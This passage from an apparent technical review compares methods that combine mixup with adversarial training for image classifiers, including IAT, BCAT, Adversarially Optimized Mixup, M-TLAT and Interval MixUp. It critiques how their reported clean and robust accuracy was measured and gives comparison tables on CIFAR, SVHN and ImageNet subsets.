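A later version of the paper adds a theoretical argument that IAT approximately minimises an upper bound on the loss when an attacker perturbs the already attacked images a little further. This bound resembles the one Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved for mixup, which covers only small attacks.

#### How solid is IAT's robust accuracy?

Lamb and colleagues checked for gradient masking in several ways. Attacks transferred from other networks were weaker than direct ones, very large changes to the inputs fooled the networks every time, and increasing PGD from 100 to 1,000 steps barely raised the error. BAT passed similar checks, but AutoAttack still cut its robust accuracy by more than half.

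Short attacks understate the error of IAT more than that of plain PGD training, and a better attack could widen the gap. With a limit of 5 levels, going from 5 to 1,000 PGD steps raised the error of plain PGD training by 1.5 points and that of IAT with mixup by 4.3. On SVHN, going from 7 to 20 steps raised the wide network's error from 45.74% to 58.40% for IAT with mixup, and from 46.97% to 53.47% for plain PGD training. Manifold Mixup had a lower SVHN error of 52.79% after 20 steps.

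#### Between-class adversarial training

In *Between-Class Adversarial Training for Improving Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification*, Wang, Jin and Wu (2023) drop the loss on unmodified pictures and blend only pairs from different classes. Their method, BCAT, runs PGD on both pictures, draws a weight λ uniformly from 0 to 1, and uses it to average the two pictures and their labels. A variant, BCAT+, replaces the weighted average of the pictures with a formula that treats them as waveforms. Each update attacks two batches of pictures to produce one batch of blends, which doubles the computation needed for the attack.

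On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, BCAT and plain PGD training both had 86.3% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 60.2% for plain PGD training, 61.7% for BCAT and 62.8% for BCAT+. On CIFAR-100, BCAT raised clean accuracy from 64.4% to 67.5% and robust accuracy from 39.5% to 41.1%.

These gains depend on conventional data augmentation (crops and flips). Without it, class mixing seems to raise clean accuracy but reduce robustness. When Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, BCAT had higher clean accuracy than plain PGD training (83.9% against 80.2%) but lower robust accuracy (50.0% against 55.7%). CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

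The attack was probably weak. In these experiments, a ResNet-18 with plain PGD training scored 60.4% at 8/255, while the ResNet-18 on RobustBench mentioned earlier scores 52.48% under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues also tried black-box attacks, but these lowered accuracy by about two points at most, so the results are not very informative. A gain of one or two points under a weak attack is little evidence of better robustness.

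### Attacking through the mixture

Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, run PGD on the blend but let it change the two originals. The network sees

λ(x + δ) + (1 − λ)(x' + δ')

and each PGD step adjusts δ and δ', both within ε, to increase the loss on the mixed label. In the full method, PGD also adjusts λ, starting from a random value and staying between 0.65 and 1. The distance that the picture moves toward its partner thus depends on where the network does badly. Bunk and colleagues describe DAT as optimising the mixing ratio adversarially, but DAT draws λ at random. The description fits their own method better.

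The label changes with λ, so the choice of loss matters. Even when the prediction is perfect, cross-entropy is higher for more evenly mixed labels. It is then 0.33 for a label of 90% cat and 10% dog, and 0.65 for 65% cat and 35% dog. An attacker maximising cross-entropy could therefore raise the loss by moving λ toward 0.65, without finding any mistake by the model. Bunk and colleagues instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which subtracts the label's own entropy and is zero whenever the prediction matches the label.

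They also compared the different orders of attack and mixing under the same conditions, except that plain PGD training ran for 80 epochs and the rest for 100. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without mixing | 83.3% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Attack, then mix | 82.5% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| Mix, then attack | 78.5% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
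| Attack through the mixture, fixed λ | 80.5% | 52.2% | 48.2% |
| Attack through the mixture, optimised λ | 79.8% | 54.0% | 48.7% |

The full method beats training without mixing by 4.2 points under PGD but by only 1.4 under AutoAttack. Mixing and then attacking gains 2.1 points under PGD and loses 0.2 under AutoAttack. Bunk and colleagues argue that their results don't rely on gradient masking, because the gradient-free Square attack rarely found adversarial examples that the other attacks had missed. That seems fair, but testing with PGD still overstates the benefit of mixing by a factor of three. BCAT's gains under a white-box attack could easily disappear under AutoAttack too.

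The second row is IAT without the loss on unmodified pictures, and it shows no gain in clean accuracy. This suggests that IAT's lower clean error comes largely from blending unmodified pictures. The comparison isn't exact, since Bunk and colleagues drew λ from Beta(0.5, 0.5) and used a different optimiser. The result is also somewhat reassuring about IAT's robustness, because accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.7 points lower than without mixing.

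#### Why the order matters

Attacking the pictures before mixing them weakens the attack on the blend. Suppose λ = 0.7 and PGD changes a value by 8 levels in both pictures. If the two changes have the same sign, the blend changes by 8 levels, but if they have opposite signs, it changes by only 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.2. When the signs are unrelated, the average size of the change is 5.6 levels. PGD also computes these changes for the two original pictures, so they may not be the most harmful ones for the blend. An attack after mixing can use all 8 levels and is computed for the picture the network will train on.

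Attacking through the mixture has the same advantage. With a fixed λ, it searches the same norm ball as attacking the finished blend, not a larger region as Bunk and colleagues claim. The total change to the blend is λδ + (1 − λ)δ', which can never exceed ε in any value and can reach every change within ε. The gradients for δ and δ' also have the same sign, so PGD pushes both in the same direction. The 1.1-point difference under AutoAttack between these two rows must come from something else, such as the random starting points or chance. The tables give no measure of variation between runs.

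Only optimising λ makes the search region larger. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where Bunk and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, it lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD by 0.1 points.

#### The geometric label rule

Changing the originals could put the blend out of step with its label. If δ moves the cat picture directly away from the dog picture, for example, the blend contains less dog than λ suggests. Bunk and colleagues therefore propose to calculate the label weight from the position of the blend:

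λ_y = 1 + (a' − m)·(b' − a') / ‖b' − a'‖²

where a' and b' are the two attacked pictures and m is their blend. The rule cuts off any result below 0 or above 1.

However, this formula always returns λ. The blend is m = λa' + (1 − λ)b', so a' − m equals −(1 − λ)(b' − a'). The fraction is then −(1 − λ), and adding 1 gives λ. To correct the label, the formula would have to measure the blend's position between the original pictures.

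Even that version would change little. If two pictures differ by 0.25 in every value, an attack of 8/255 along the line between them would shift the label weight by about 0.13. An attack in a direction unrelated to that line would typically shift it by only about 0.002.

The geometric rule made almost no difference in the experiment. A wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 had 52.64% accuracy under AutoAttack without the rule and 52.69% with it. Bunk and colleagues conclude that attacks rarely point along the line between two pictures. That is probably true, but the formula as printed would have made no difference either way.

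### Mixing first, then attacking

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, wanted networks that withstand both attacks and common problems such as noise, blur and fog. Their method, M-TLAT, blends two pictures with mixup and then takes one FGSM step toward a randomly chosen class. The label gives that class a share equal to ε:

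(1 − ε)·(mixed label) + ε·(target class)

When ε = 0.02 and the target is truck, M-TLAT labels a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog as 68.6% cat, 29.4% dog and 2% truck. It thus adds weight to the target class, whereas AIT takes weight away from it. The added weight is small because ε varies between 0 and 0.025 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale. Each update also includes an equal number of unattacked blends.

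Laugros and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. To see the effect of the labels, they left out mixup and compared forms of one-step adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 73.3% with ordinary training, 68.3% with targeted FGSM and original labels, 67.1% with label smoothing, and 69.4% with the target class added to the label. They argue that an attack toward "truck" adds faint features that predict trucks, so a label that includes "truck" describes the picture better.

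Adding mixup brought clean accuracy slightly above the 73.3% of ordinary training, and the network was also more robust than an ordinarily trained one to every common corruption that Laugros and colleagues tested. Under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.04, however, M-TLAT's ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy was 0.08, so the network classified only about 6% of the attacked pictures correctly. Without mixup, the ratio was 0.10 and the accuracy under attack was about 7%, so mixup improved clean accuracy but not robustness to PGD.

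The other attacks produced far higher ratios. The white-box C&W attack left accuracy unchanged, but PGD fooled the same network on most pictures, so the C&W result reflects how the attack was run more than how robust the network is.

In the same tests, IAT had a ratio of 0.01 under PGD. Laugros and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the order of mixing and attacking. But they trained IAT with one-step FGSM, so the comparison doesn't apply to the PGD version that Lamb and colleagues tested.

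### Interval MixUp: a certified region around the blend

*SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search for an adversarial input with a calculation that covers every input in a box. It addresses continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and should not forget the earlier ones. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates separate weights for each task.

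Interval bound propagation carries a box of possible values through the network layer by layer. If a layer computes 2a − 3b, and a and b can each vary by up to 0.1, the result can vary by up to 0.5. At the end, every class has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score of the true class exceeds the highest score of every other class, no change within the input box can alter the answer. The method treats the values in each layer as if they varied independently, so the bounds become looser as the box grows.

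Interval MixUp applies this to blends. It places a box around each blend, with radius

ε' = |2λ − 1|·ε

The box's radius is the full ε at either original, 0.6ε for a blend that is 80% cat, and zero at the midpoint. Shrinking the box keeps the bounds tighter. If ε is at most half the ℓ∞ distance between the two originals, every point in the box is also at least as close to the original that makes up more of the blend as it is to the other. The distances Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes are large enough to guarantee this at ε = 8/255.

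#### Does it avoid mixing labels?

Krukowski and colleagues state that their method avoids label interpolation and instead weights two losses, one for each label. For an unperturbed blend z, this loss is

λ·L(θ, z, y) + (1 − λ)·L(θ, z, y')

Cross-entropy is target-linear, so this is exactly the loss on the mixed label. For this part, the distinction is only one of notation.

Unlike the first part of the loss, the second part, which covers the box, uses different scores for each label. For the label "cat", it combines the lowest score for "cat" with the highest scores for all other classes. For "dog", it combines the lowest score for "dog" with the highest scores for all other classes, including "cat". The two losses come from different predictions, so the formula can't combine them into one loss with a mixed label.

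If the two classes are cat and dog, a blend might be 80% cat, with bounds that allow the probability of "cat" to lie anywhere between 50% and 90%. The worst loss for "cat" is then −log 0.5, or 0.69, and the worst loss for "dog" is −log 0.1, or 2.30. Weighting these losses by the blend's proportions gives 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 2.30, or about 1.02. Any single prediction in that range has a loss of at most 0.69 against the mixed label, because the probability of "cat" can't be both 50% and 90%.

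This second part would have the same expected loss as a version of DAT that moves each picture toward its partner, keeps its label, and uses the box of radius ε'. The proof of equivalence also applies to the worst-case loss if both orders of a pair are equally likely, because the radius is the same for λ and 1 − λ. Attacks made after or through the mixing with a mixed label, as in the experiments by Bunk and colleagues, don't have this equivalence. They look for one change that raises the loss on the combination of labels, while training with kept labels would look for a separate change for each label.

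#### Results

On Split CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 divided into successive tasks, Interval MixUp raised clean accuracy from 64.24% to 67.45% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.91% to 63.08%. On Rotated MNIST, it raised clean accuracy from 95.62% to 98.32% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 85.64% to 82.91%. The network is given each picture's task, which makes classification easier, so these figures aren't comparable with those for ordinary CIFAR-100 or MNIST. Each AutoAttack figure is an average of only two runs.

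With Interval MixUp, the Split CIFAR-100 network scored a puzzling 46.48% under FGSM, nearly 17 points less than under AutoAttack. If the two attacks had the same limit, the true robust accuracy could not exceed 46.48%, because every picture on which FGSM fools the network has an adversarial example within that limit. Krukowski and colleagues attribute the low FGSM scores to a mismatch between the limits used in training and testing. A larger limit for FGSM than for AutoAttack would explain the scores, but then they couldn't be compared directly.

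Verified accuracy is the share of pictures for which the bounds prove the answer correct, so it doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. Krukowski and colleagues report much higher verified accuracy with Interval MixUp than without it, based on one random seed. This is stronger evidence than accuracy under attack that the blending helps their certified training.

### Is the gain in clean or robust accuracy?

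The table gives accuracy without and with mixing. The limit is 8/255 for the first eight rows and 0.04 for M-TLAT. For M-TLAT, "without" means the same targeted training without mixup.

| Method | Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, without → with | Robust accuracy, without → with | Attack | AutoAttack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAT, mixup | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 87.7% → 93.6% | 45.1% → 45.1% | 20-step PGD | No |
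| IAT, mixup | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.9% → 89.9% | 39.0% → 38.4% | 20-step PGD | No |
| IAT, mixup | SVHN, wide ResNet | 93.9% → 96.5% | 46.5% → 41.6% | 20-step PGD | No |
| BCAT+ | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 86.3% → 86.3% | 60.2% → 62.8% | White-box | No |
| BCAT+ | SVHN, ResNet-34 | 92.5% → 94.8% | 71.8% → 75.9% | White-box | No |
| Adversarially Optimized Mixup | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.3% → 79.8% | 47.3% → 48.7% | AutoAttack | **Yes** |
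| Adversarially Optimized Mixup | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 86.2% → 85.1% | 52.0% → 52.6% | AutoAttack | **Yes** |
| Adversarially Optimized Mixup | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.7% → 52.0% | 24.9% → 29.1% | 100-step PGD | No |
| M-TLAT | 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 | 69.4% → above 73.3% | about 7% → about 6% | 10-step PGD | No |
| Interval MixUp | Split CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 64.2% → 67.5% | 60.9% → 63.1% | AutoAttack | **Yes** |
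| Interval MixUp | Split miniImageNet | 59.5% → 62.7% | 56.2% → 57.9% | AutoAttack | **Yes** |
| Interval MixUp | Rotated MNIST | 95.6% → 98.3% | 85.6% → 82.9% | AutoAttack | **Yes** |

IAT, which includes unmodified blends in every update, produces the largest gains, and these are in clean accuracy. M-TLAT also includes unmodified blends and shows a similar pattern. Adversarially Optimized Mixup trains only on attacked blends and improves robust accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it loses more clean accuracy than it gains in accuracy under AutoAttack. Interval MixUp improves both clean and robust accuracy on two of its three datasets, with the larger gain in clean accuracy on both.

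None of these combinations comes close to the current benchmark results on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 entry on RobustBench has 85.71% clean accuracy and 52.48% robust accuracy, both higher than those of the ResNet-18 trained with Adversarially Optimized Mixup. IAT, with 93.6% clean accuracy, would be more competitive if its 45.1% robust accuracy held up under AutoAttack, but Lamb and colleagues tested it only against FGSM, PGD and transferred attacks.
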